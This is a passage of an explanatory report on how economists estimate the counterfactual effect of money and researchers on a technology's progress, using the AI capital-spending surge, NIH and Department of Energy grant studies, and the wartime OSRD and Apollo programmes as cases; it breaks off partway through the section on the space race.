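# Estimating how much money and talent speed up a technology

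## What a counterfactual estimate has to show

The counterfactual effect of investment on a technology is the difference between the progress that happened and the progress that would have happened without the investment. Economists of innovation estimate this effect to judge research grants and other public spending on science, while researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) use it to judge how much sooner powerful systems arrive because of money and hiring. Nobody can observe the progress that would have happened without the investment, so every estimate combines data with an argument about what that progress would have been.

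AI is the largest current case. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports the capital expenditure (spending on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They spent $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts, mostly from the firms' own managers, put 2026 at $755 billion. Their spending would then rise from 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026, while the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%.

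Those forecasts date from June 2026, and most of the firms have since raised theirs. The June figures for the four firms other than Oracle add up to $690 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that by the end of October these four expected to spend $720–740 billion, and that they had spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The next day, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported a total of up to $828 billion for the same four firms and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI.

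These totals measure AI spending only roughly. They include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud services, cover spending worldwide, and are not adjusted for inflation. They also leave out salaries and spending by smaller owners of data centres. But the rise is so steep that correcting for these problems would hardly change its shape. A counterfactual estimate has to show what AI would look like today without that rise.

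### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

Technologies improve even without extra spending, because researchers keep working on the old budgets and useful ideas arrive from neighbouring fields. Comparing AI before 2024 with AI afterwards would therefore credit the spending with progress that would have happened anyway. Jaffe (2013), in *Performance Evaluation of Policies and Programmes*, likened a policy to a new drug, which is not shown to work just because the patient gets better.

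A second, more serious difficulty is the selection problem. Investors and funding agencies favour fields that already look promising. A field's promise then raises both its funding and its progress, so the two rise together whether or not the funding achieved anything. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) points out that if public money for medical research goes to the areas with the most potential, funding and private patents will correlate even if the funding is unproductive.

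Suppose one field would improve by 40% a year and another by 5%, with or without new money, and funders who can tell them apart put all their money into the first. Anyone comparing the two fields would credit the money with 35 percentage points of progress a year, even though it had no effect. The same comparison can understate the effect of money when funders choose a problem because it has stalled.

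Wachter and Wachter's model of the AI boom builds in the selection problem, because AI productivity jumps first, by a factor of about 2.7, and firms respond by investing. The two economists chose that factor to justify the spending they project for 2027, and they note that the boom appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data. So the paper shows that a coherent account of the surge can put progress before the money, but it doesn't establish that progress came first.

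Comparing winners and losers within one grant programme has the same problem, because committees pick the proposals they expect to succeed. A UK government study of 107 evaluations lists this among the main difficulties of the field. Jaffe (2002), in *Building Programme Evaluation into the Design of Public Research-Support Programmes*, proposed that agencies award part of their grants at random, or at least keep the committee's rankings so that researchers can compare applicants of similar promise. Where agencies have done neither, economists look for a natural experiment, meaning an event or rule that changes an input for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects, but good ones are scarce. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, reviewed 30 studies and found that many compared trends in funded and unfunded groups or looked at applicants on either side of a cut-off, while few used randomised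 trials.

### Two histories, one of them missing

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the framework behind these methods, building on the statistician Donald Rubin. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, judged much empirical work in economics to be closer to it in spirit than to the rival approach, which draws causes as arrows in a diagram. Each case has two potential outcomes. Let Y₁ be the state of a technology on some date with the inflow of money or people, and Y₀ its state on the same date without it. Then

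effect of the inflow = Y₁ − Y₀

Nobody can observe both terms for the same case, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. He described two ways around it. The first is to assume that the case would have stayed the same if left alone, as an engineer might with a well-understood machine. For AI, this amounts to the before-and-after comparison. The second is to average over many cases with and without the treatment. That works for grants, firms or areas of medicine, but there is only one history of AI, and anyone who applies an average from grants to AI has to argue that AI responds in the same way. Holland stressed that both approaches depend on assumptions that data usually cannot test.

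He also insisted that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative, so an estimate has to specify what would have happened without the cause. An inflow is a rise in the money or people entering a field above what would otherwise have entered. If the five firms' spending would have stayed at its 2022 level, the inflow for 2026 is $600 billion. If it would have grown by 20% a year anyway, reaching about $321 billion by 2026, the inflow is $434 billion. Two analysts can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the effect of "the surge" because their counterfactuals remove different amounts of money.

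### From money to consequences

Between the money and anything people care about lie four links.

**Money to research input.** Research input is the real quantity of researchers, equipment and computing working on a problem, with price changes removed. Additionality is the share of an inflow that becomes extra research input. It falls short of 100% when higher salaries and chip prices absorb some of the money, when a laboratory hires people away from similar work elsewhere, or when a public grant pays for research that a firm would have funded anyway. Much AI spending is also not meant for research. Some compute, the computing power behind AI, is used to train systems and run experiments, and some is used to run finished systems for customers, which is called inference. Amazon's chief executive said in October 2026 that inference brings in well over half of the AI revenue from the company's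 cloud business, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. Revenue shares don't measure shares of computing, but the remark is reason enough not to treat $755 billion as a research budget.

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the results, because teams duplicate one another's work and people may already be working on the best ideas. The usual measure of this relationship is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. The returns to research, r, is the long-run percentage rise in the level of a technology from one per cent more research input. In the standard model, r equals λ/β, where λ is the elasticity of new improvements to research input and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the technology advances. Results also appear late and in unexpected places.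 A study that follows only the recipients of money or staff will miss spillovers, which are effects on other people or firms.

**Results to arrival dates.** A time shift is how much earlier a milestone arrives because of the inflow. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) describes a simple case in which all innovation stops for one year and then exactly the same projects resume, so the economy reaches every later level of productivity one year late. A surge is harder to convert into years, because the answer depends on r and on how fast research input was already growing. Extra results may also fail to bring a milestone forward, either because a rival was about to find the same thing or because something else, such as electricity supply, was holding the milestone back.

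**Arrival dates to benefit or harm.** Jones and Summers value a year of American innovation by the extra income it brings in every later year, and on conservative assumptions they put the average gain at about $5 for each $1 spent. This method treats earlier arrival as good, which is disputed for AI. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, and some work does both. Money or talent that brings powerful AI systems forward shortens the time available for safety research but may also fund more of it. Private profit is a poor guide to whether society benefits, since a firm can gain by taking customers from a competitor while society gains little.

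When each link has an elasticity, the elasticities multiply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to work out how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. In an invented example, if 1% more money buys 0.6% more research input, and 1% more input yields 0.5% more results, then 1% more money yields 0.3% more results. One weak link is enough to make the whole effect small. The rule holds for small changes, but the five firms' spending is on course to rise almost fivefold in four years, and the elasticities may not stay constant over that range.

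### One more dollar, a whole surge and one firm's share

People who ask how money affects a technology may want to know the effect of one more dollar (the marginal effect), the average effect of everything a surge brought in, or the effect of a single actor's share. These effects differ when returns diminish.

In a hypothetical field, the number of advances each year equals the square root of research input in millions of dollars. Without a surge, the field has $100 million of input and makes 10 advances. If four firms enter with $200 million each, input rises to $900 million and advances rise to 30.

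| Question | Comparison | Extra advances | Extra advances per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would a little more money add now? | slightly above $900 million against $900 million | very few | 1.7 |
| What did the whole surge add? | $900 million against $100 million | 20 | 2.5 |
| What does one firm add if nobody would replace it? | $900 million against $700 million | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| What does one firm add if others would replace half its input? | $900 million against $800 million | 1.7 | 0.9 |

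If one firm that supplied a quarter of the inflow had stayed out, the field would have lost 3.5 advances, or fewer if others had stepped in. That is less than a quarter of the total gain, which would be 5 advances. Adding up the four firms' separate effects gives about 14 advances, while the surge as a whole added 20. The totals differ because each firm's effect is measured with the other three present, and the surge's effect is measured against a field with all four absent. A firm can therefore truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, even when the four firms together have tripled the pace.

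Jones and Summers made a comparable calculation for research across the US economy. In early growth models, where progress rises in direct proportion to the number of researchers, marginal and average returns are equal. With diminishing returns, they estimate that the marginal return is 0.28 to 0.86 times the average. At the low end, doubling investment in innovation raises innovative output by only 17%. The range is wide because it depends on whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and they report finding no clear answer in the literature. Even at the lowest value, each extra dollar yields $3.70 of benefit, so a marginal return far below the average can still justify the spending.

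### What counts as progress

Economists who study research often count patents, which carry dates and cite earlier work, so an analyst can trace them to a grant. But most academic research never leads to a patent, and a few patents are worth far more than the rest. The US government guide *Performance Measures* warns that patent counts are low in basic research and vary widely from year to year when the numbers are small. An analyst who looks only at the field a grant was meant for can also miss many of the resulting patents. Azoulay and colleagues found that half of the patents resulting from US medical research grants were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. Counts of scientific papers are a closer measure of basic research, but they treat a minor result the same as a major one and omit whatever companies keep secret.

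Training compute gives a more natural scale. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to train a system to a given level of ability. By one version of this measure, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Such a number is easy to use in an elasticity, but it measures only how much less compute developers need to repeat an old achievement and doesn't cover abilities that no system had in 2019.

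Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, reflect new abilities. Two common summaries are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and the time horizon from the research group METR, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. Cunningham and colleagues use the index but consider both measures flawed. A one-point gain has no fixed value outside the test, and scores stop rising once systems get nearly everything right. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving AI code, from broad ones that matter across the economy. Narrow abilities can improve much faster than broad ones.

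Comparing milestone dates is the most direct way to tell whether a technology arrived earlier, but the date it would have arrived without the extra money or talent has to be estimated. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, asked firms which of their innovations would have been substantially delayed without academic research. The firms estimated that these would have taken at least nine years longer on average. Mansfield conceded that industrial or government researchers might have supplied the same knowledge, though the firms thought this extremely unlikely. The nine-year figure covers only innovations that firms had already identified as dependent on academic research, so it does not apply to the typical new product.

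## What extra research grants produce

Research grants offer the best chance of avoiding the selection problem, because agencies rank applications before funding them and keep records of the ones they reject. Economists use those records to compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, or to find research areas that received extra money through a quirk in the budget rules. They have also traced finished drugs back to the grants behind them. The results range from one additional paper for $1.7 million to a link between grants and half of all new drugs, largely because the methods measure different things.

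### Applicants just above and just below the line

Suppose an agency scores every proposal and funds them from the top until the money runs out. The last proposal funded and the first one rejected are probably about equally good. If applicants who narrowly won grants later publish more than those who narrowly missed, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. They plot later results against the score, fit a line on each side of the cut-off, and take the jump between the two lines as the effect of the grant. This works only if nothing except the grant changes abruptly at the cut-off, which would not be true if officials moved the cut-off to fund a proposal they favoured.

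*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) applied this design to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. It covered every application, successful or not, for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. The NIH sometimes funds applications out of order, so a score above the line made a grant more likely but not certain, and the estimate has to allow for this. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years. This was a 7% increase, which implies that similar scientists without the grant published about 14 papers in the same period.

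The low return of one paper for $1.7 million may understate what research money produces. Jacob and Lefgren point out that the result fits a competitive market for research funding, in which scientists who lose an NIH grant get money from somewhere else. Comparing winners with losers would then measure the effect of winning that particular grant, which can be much smaller than the effect of having the money at all.

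To see how much this matters, take a cut-off where every laboratory would publish 6 papers in five years with no outside money, plus 4 papers for each $1 million it spends. The agency's grant is worth $1 million. Of the rejected laboratories, 60% find another $1 million elsewhere, and so do 10% of the funded ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Average per laboratory | Just above the line | Just below the line | Difference |
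|---|---|---|---|
| Grant from the agency | $1.0 million | $0 | $1.0 million |
| Money from elsewhere | $0.1 million | $0.6 million | −$0.5 million |
| Total spending | $1.1 million | $0.6 million | $0.5 million |
| Papers in five years | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.0 |

Suppose $1 million in grants raises scientists' total spending by only $0.5 million and leads to 2 extra papers. The extra spending produces 4 papers per $1 million, but an analyst who doesn't know the scientists' total budgets would calculate only 2. Jacob and Lefgren could not see all of the scientists' other funding, so their estimate probably understates the effect of the money.

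The grant's effect on science as a whole depends on where the rejected laboratories got their replacement money. If it came from a charity with a fixed budget, other applicants received less, and the comparison leaves out the papers they would have produced. In that case, the agency's grant added the full 4 papers. But if universities supplied the money from reserves they would not otherwise have spent, each rejection brought new money into research, and the agency's grant added only 2 papers.

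*The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) found a similarly modest effect in New Zealand, where winners of Marsden Fund grants published 3–5% more papers a year. The researchers were surprised to find no systematic evidence that reviewers' opinions of the shortlisted proposals predicted later success. If that is true of other agencies, selection bias is a smaller problem when comparing applicants on a shortlist than when comparing whole fields.

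### Why small energy firms gained more

Grants to small energy firms had much larger effects on the recipients. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) studied ranked applicants to the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research programme. Winning a first-stage grant, typically about $150,000, raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital (money from investors who buy stakes in young companies) from 10% to 19%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), also reports large gains in patents and revenue. Its appendix plots the number of applicants at each rank and their chance of getting venture capital, as predicted from their age, location, earlier patents and earlier finance. A jump in either plot at the cut-off between winners and losers would have suggested that the winners already differed from the losers before the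 grants.

The firms probably had fewer other sources of funding than the medical scientists did. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* explains that clean-energy products take a long time to develop, need a lot of capital and often fail, and that the absence of a carbon price makes them harder to sell. Cohen (2026) also lists thin private markets among the difficulties in the Department of Energy's fields. Howell's results support this, since the grants did more for firms that were short of finance. She thinks the grants helped by paying for prototypes, and doubts that investors treated them as a sign of quality.

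The same programme also offers a second-stage grant of $1 million, which is more than six times as large as the first but had much less effect. According to Howell's summary in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, it had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. Almost 40% of the first-stage winners never applied for it. Howell describes this as adverse selection, meaning that the stronger firms tended not to apply, which left a weaker pool of applicants.

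Some of the contrast with the NIH also comes from how the results are measured, since the two programmes look further apart in percentages than in dollars. A grant almost doubles a firm's chance of getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%, but it still takes about 11 grants to produce one more venture-backed firm. At $150,000 per grant, that comes to roughly $1.7 million, the same as the cost of one extra paper in Jacob and Lefgren's study, though nobody knows how many papers a venture-backed firm is worth.

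Competition for investors could bias Howell's estimate upwards. If an investor could fund only one energy firm and chose the grant winner over the loser, the loser's chances would fall as the winner's rose, widening the gap between them without any new money entering the field. Howell looked for this and found no sign that winners harmed losers. But her data don't show whether total venture capital for energy rose, so investors may have diverted the money from firms that never applied for a grant.

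Other cut-off studies of grants to firms have had mixed results. Howell found a positive effect, but Bronzini and Iachini (2014) found no overall effect in a limited geographical area, according to the slides for *The causal effects of R&D grants*. The European Union's SME Instrument, which funds small and medium-sized firms, had sizeable effects on investment, patents and outside finance. These effects tended to be larger for smaller and younger firms, which fits the idea that grants help most where other money is scarce.

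Cut-off studies have two limits that better data on the applicants would not remove. They compare proposals near the funding cut-off, so they reveal little about the proposals an agency ranks highest or those it would never have considered. They also miss spillovers to people who did not apply. If rejected applicants do better research because they read the winners' papers, the gap between the two groups narrows and the study underestimates the benefit of the grants.

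### Windfalls from the budget rules

To catch spillovers, economists have to compare whole areas of research, and that brings the selection problem back. They can get round it with an instrument, which is something that changes how much money an area receives but has no other effect on its results. The calculation is then

effect of one more dollar = (difference in results between areas with larger and smaller windfalls) ÷ (difference in their funding)

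Azoulay and colleagues found an instrument in the way the NIH chooses grants. The process has three steps:

1. A committee of specialists in one scientific topic, such as cell signalling, scores applications that concern many different diseases.
2. The NIH converts each score into a rank within that committee.
3. The institute responsible for a disease, such as cancer, collects its applications from all the committees and funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out.

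A cancer application's chances therefore depend partly on which other applications the same committee happens to review. If the applications on other diseases are weak that year, the cancer application ranks higher and may win a grant that an equally good application to another committee does not.

The economists illustrate this with a simplified case in which every grant is worth $2 million. The cancer institute can afford nine grants, and the economists look at the five applications just above its funding line and the five just below it. Cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five of these ten applications, with the same average score and average rank, but cell signalling wins three grants and tumour physiology wins two. One tumour physiology application loses to a cell signalling application that had a worse score but faced weaker competition in its own committee. The extra $2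 million is a windfall for cell signalling, which did not receive it for being more promising.

Azoulay and colleagues grouped 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 into 14,085 research areas, each a combination of disease, scientific topic and year. They looked at 25 applications on either side of each institute's funding cutoff and compared areas with the same number of applications in that range, allowing for differences in scores and ranks. The windfalls made up 5.6% of an area's funding on average. The researchers traced the windfalls' effects in patents granted up to 2012.

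The crucial assumption is that windfalls are unrelated to an area's promise. If they were related, an area that got a windfall one year would probably get another the next, and would also win more of the grants far above the funding line. The economists found neither pattern.

The journal version of *Public R&D Investments* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) estimates that an additional $10 million for a research area leads to 2.7 more private patents. The first draft put the figure at 3.1, and a later draft put it at 2.3. These differences are a reason not to take the decimal places too seriously, but all three versions agree that the money had an effect.

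Their estimate of 2.3 also accounts for firms that would have done the research anyway. The economists counted every private patent in the same research area, including those that cite no NIH-funded work. If public money had just replaced private money, more patents would have cited NIH research but the total would have stayed the same. Instead, the total rose slightly more than the number of patents citing NIH research did. Some firms may still have cut back, but other gains made up for any cuts.

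Few of these patents matter much for patients. An extra $10 million in grants produced 0.05 to 0.08 patents linked to drugs that were approved or in advanced trials, or roughly one for every $125–200 million. A 1% increase in funding therefore produced 0.4% to 0.6% more of these drug-linked patents (an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6), and the elasticity for private patents in general is similar.

The method's main weakness is that it measures only the effect of unexpected money, which arrives after scientists have written their proposals, so it misses the effect of people moving into a field because they expect funding. A simpler comparison, which includes expected funding, gave 3.6 patents per $10 million instead of 2.3. The difference may arise because expected money attracts people to the field, or because the simpler comparison doesn't fully remove the selection problem.

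### Patents by people who got no grant

*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) also studies the Department of Energy's grants for small firms, but uses a different source of windfalls. Some US states automatically add money when a local firm wins a federal grant, and these policies vary between states and over time. A technology whose grant winners happen to be in states that add money therefore gets more funding than one whose winners are elsewhere.

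The two economists matched the wording of the department's calls for proposals to classes of patents, as the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* explains for an earlier version of the study. This let them see whether patenting rose in technologies close to the funded ones, whoever owned the patents. Following citations from the recipients' patents would have missed people who learned from the research without citing it.

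For every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced three more, so an evaluation that followed only the recipients would have found a quarter of the patents. About 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States, which amounts to 1.8 additional domestic patents for each one by a recipient. In an earlier version, Lanahan and Myers reported that it costs much more to produce patents in a chosen technology than to produce patents of any kind, because so many of the benefits end up in other fields. The total number of patents therefore overstates how much the money speeds up one particular technology.

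These results depend on the state policies being unrelated to local prospects. If a state started matching grants just as its technology industry started growing quickly, or introduced other help for inventors at the same time, the estimate would overstate the effect of the matching money. The results also depend on how well similar wording identifies similar technologies, especially for patents far removed from the original grant.

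### The NIH with 40% less money

Cut-off and windfall studies measure small changes in funding. In 2025 Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat published a paper in *Science* about a very large one. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used reviewers' scores to identify "at-risk" grants, the lowest-ranked 40% of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007, which a smaller agency would not have funded. For simplicity, they assumed that every NIH institute would have lost the same share of its budget.

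They then looked for these grants in the patents of 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. All were small-molecule drugs, which patients often take as pills. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) give the main counts.

| Connection to NIH research | Drugs linked to any NIH grant | Drugs linked to an at-risk grant |
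|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges support from the grant | 40 | 14 (2.5%) |
| A patent cites at least one paper that the grant funded | 331 | 286 (51.4%) |
| At least a quarter of the patent citations are to such papers | no figure | 65 (11.7%) |

The counts of 14 and 286 drugs differ mostly because one kind of link between a drug and a grant is easier to make than the other. A patent acknowledges a grant when the grant supported the invention itself, and few drug patents come from publicly funded laboratories. Of the 40 drugs with a patent that acknowledged a grant, 14 (35%) had a patent that acknowledged an at-risk grant. That share is close to the 40% of grants that the economists removed.

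Citations are far more common, so a drug's patents can easily include at least one to a paper from an at-risk grant. If the patents cite 20 papers and each paper independently has a 5% chance of coming from such a grant, the chance that at least one does is 64%, even though on average 19 of the 20 do not. In the data, of the drugs whose patents cited any NIH-funded paper, 86% had patents that cited at least one from an at-risk grant.

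None of these counts measures how many drugs would be missing without the grants. A paper caused a drug, in the sense needed here, only if the drug would have arrived later or not at all without it. Patent applicants cite some papers for legal reasons, to record what was already known. Another laboratory might have made the same discovery, or the scientist might have done the work with other money. Even the 14 drugs with acknowledgements might have reached patients in some other way.

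The data also omit some effects that a cut would have had. The economists left out vaccines, other biological medicines, medical devices and grants awarded after 2007. They also could not trace a discovery that led to a drug only through a second discovery, or count the scientists whom a cut would have kept from training. The true number of lost drugs could therefore be below 14 or above 286.

MIT News quotes Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat as warning that a citation does not mean "that the drug in question could never have been developed in its absence". They responded to this problem with the test requiring a quarter of a drug's citations, but even a large share of citations shows only a link. They are more confident about the total effect than about individual drugs. Times Higher Education's *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* quotes them as writing, without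 giving a number, that large permanent cuts would have meant "substantially fewer medical innovations". Good Science Project goes further and concludes that about 12% of the drugs seem to depend substantially on at-risk grants.

The windfall study's elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6 provides a rough check on that bolder claim. If it held for so large a change, a 40% cut would have reduced the number of important drug patents by 18% to 26%. This supports the economists' view that the loss would have been substantial, though it is much less than the 51.4% in headlines. But the elasticity was estimated from windfalls averaging 5.6% of an area's funding, and the study provides no evidence that it applies to a cut seven times as large.

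### Why the estimates do not scale up

The same objection applies to a surge in funding. A fivefold rise, about the size of the AI surge, is a 400% increase, and multiplying that by an elasticity of 0.5 gives 200% more results. If the elasticity instead stays at 0.5 throughout the rise, results grow by a factor of the square root of five, or 124%. A study of small windfalls cannot show which figure is nearer the truth.

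There is less evidence than one might expect that extra money lowers returns by forcing an agency to fund worse proposals. Reviewers in New Zealand could not predict which shortlisted proposals would succeed, and Clancy reports no evidence that the links between drugs and at-risk grants reflected lower-quality work. If many good proposals go unfunded, an agency could expand for some time before quality suffered.

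The supply of researchers is a more likely bottleneck. One more grant is too small to change what scientists earn, so the winner can hire at the going rate. In a surge, everyone tries to hire at once. Dugoua (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, points out that if the number of inventors can't grow in response, extra money for energy research may only raise wages. Replacement funding is also harder to find when many scientists lose grants at once. A scientist who narrowly misses a grant may find other money, but if the NIH had rejected 40% of its grant holders, they would all have been asking the same few charities and universities for support.

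Some effects work in the opposite direction. Students and established scientists can anticipate a lasting surge in funding and train for it, which they can't do for a windfall, and a larger field may produce more spillovers. So an estimate from small grants could be too high or too low for a surge, and we can't tell which from grant evidence alone.

Wartime research contracts and the doubling of the NIH's budget come closer to the right scale, but there are few such episodes to study. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* describes the same trade-off in research on whole economies. Studying the entire United States captures spillovers anywhere in the country, but gives economists only about 70 years of data from one country.

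## What large surges of money have done

Economists have studied a few historical surges in funding because small windfalls can't show how a field responds to a fivefold rise. The two best known are the US government's research contracts in the Second World War and the race to the Moon. Places that won wartime contracts produced more patents for decades afterwards. NASA's contractors grew quickly, but economists found little evidence that the contractors or their neighbours became more productive.

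### Comparing changes instead of levels

In a surge, no committee draws a line between nearly identical winners and losers. Economists instead compare how funded and unfunded places, industries or technologies changed over time. They call the basic method difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the funded group) − (change in the unfunded group)

Suppose a county with research contracts goes from 100 patents a year to 180, while a county without them goes from 60 to 90. The method subtracts the second county's gain of 30 from the first's gain of 80, which gives an estimate that the contracts added 50 patents a year. The counties can start at different levels, but the estimate relies on the assumption that both would have changed by the same number of patents without the contracts, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. If both would instead have grown by the same percentage,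 the first county would have reached 150 without the contracts, and the contracts added only 30.

Nobody can observe whether the trends would have stayed parallel without the money. Economists can check that they were parallel before it arrived, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't rule out some other event that affected the funded group at the same time. Sometimes they use a triple difference, which adds another comparison, for example between electronics and furniture in the same county, to remove the effects of anything that affected the whole county.

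Difference-in-differences works badly when only one region is affected and no other region resembles it. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) faced this problem in *The Economic Costs of Conflict* when they estimated what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. They built a weighted average of other Spanish regions, called a synthetic control, that resembled the Basque economy before the violence, and treated the later gap between the two as the effect. The method doesn't require any single region to follow the Basque trend, but it assumes that the synthetic control would have continued to track the Basque economy without the violence.

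For AI, the blend would have to be made of other technologies. The weights normally can't be negative and must add up to one, so the blend can't improve faster than the fastest-improving technology in it. If AI was already improving faster than all the other technologies before the surge, no blend will match it. Neighbouring technologies such as computer chips are also poor choices, because the AI money has reached them.

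### Wartime research contracts

Before the Second World War, the US federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee for military research, which became part of a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) a year later. OSRD contracted the work out to universities and firms. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the budget grew 23-fold, from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in the third.

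Gross and Sampat traced the long-run effects in a second study, *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They collected records of all 2,254 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, and of the resulting patents. The contracts covered radar, penicillin, early work on the atomic bomb and much else. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the prewar share.

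The wartime funding partly avoids the selection problem, because OSRD chose projects for military use and gave little thought to commercial promise. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because officials saw rockets as weapons for a later war. Radar accounted for 6.6% of OSRD's patents but only 0.2% of US patents from 1933 to 1940. However, OSRD also considered whether a project was feasible, and it gave the work to whoever could deliver good results fastest, so the places where those researchers worked might have prospered anyway.

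To deal with this, Gross and Sampat divided US patents into clusters, each a combination of a county and a technology such as communications. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. Their main equation is

ln(patents in year t) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect removes lasting differences between clusters, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. βₜ then measures how much more patenting had grown by year t in clusters with a larger OSRD share. Until 1940, growth did not differ significantly with OSRD share, so the clusters that later received the most money weren't already increasing their patenting faster.

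Five years of OSRD funding opened a gap in patenting between clusters that was still growing 25 years later. The estimated effect of a cluster's OSRD share jumped during the war, dipped when the contracts ended, and then rose until the data stop in 1970. Doubling a cluster's share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

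The most extreme example is Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the main radar laboratory. The county's communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to about their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level. A 1946 MIT account, which Gross and Sampat quote, claimed that five years of work on radar had advanced the field by 25 years. That would be a time shift of about 20 years, but MIT was not a neutral judge of its own laboratory.

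Employment also seems to have risen where patenting did. In electrical and electronic manufacturing, industries in counties where OSRD had funded related patents employed roughly 90% more people in 1980 than the same industries elsewhere. Gross and Sampat had no employment figures from before the war, so they couldn't check whether these industries were already growing faster. Their data on new firms go back to 1920 and are more reassuring. Where the OSRD share was twice as high, there were about 15–25% more new firms in the 1940s and 1950s, and more than twice as many by the 1970s.

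Looking at why a temporary programme had such lasting effects, Gross and Sampat found that other companies moved into the clusters, new ones started up, and inventors increasingly cited local work. OSRD's own contractors explain little of the growth, and neither do patents that cite OSRD's inventions. Continued government money doesn't explain it either, since clusters with high and low government funding after the war gained by similar amounts. Gross and Sampat also found little sign that the results came from military orders for equipment, which brought down production costs in the same years. The whole effect comes from the 5% of counties that patented most in the 1930s, and it was about twice as large in clusters with a leading university.

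### Creation or relocation

When a company moves its research into a funded cluster, another place loses that research. Gross and Sampat found that patenting declined after the war in clusters that had received little OSRD money. They warn that their estimates measure the widening gap between places, which can differ from the amount of extra invention. A hypothetical case, in which two regions each start with 100 patents, shows how much the gap and the extra invention can differ.

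| What the money does | Funded region | Unfunded region | Estimated effect | True national gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates 20 patents in the funded region | 120 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Moves 20 patents from the unfunded region | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Produces knowledge worth 20 patents to each region | 120 | 120 | 0 | 40 |

Comparing a funded region with an unfunded one counts relocation twice, because the funded region gains what the other loses. The comparison also leaves out any discovery that helps both regions equally. The same problems arise when economists compare fields of research. If a surge of money draws physicists into radar, the fields they leave look worse, and radar's gain appears larger than it is.

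Gross and Sampat also compared the United States with Britain and France. In the technologies with the most OSRD funding, patenting after the war rose over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries, after allowing for the difference between the countries in technologies with no OSRD funding. Moves between American counties can't explain that gap. But American inventors could still have switched to electronics from other technologies, so the result is better evidence that the war changed what Americans invented than that it increased how much they invented. The comparison also leaves out whatever Britain and France gained from American discoveries.

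### The race to the Moon

The space race was a larger surge than OSRD. In 2021 dollars, NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, and its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied how this surge affected American manufacturing.

The selection problem arises here too, because NASA was in a hurry and bought from firms that already had the right skills. In their 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme, rather than NASA's choices, to identify industries that were useful for spaceflight. Soviet engineers chose technologies to suit their own mission and strengths, so their choices shouldn't depend on which American industries were about to boom.

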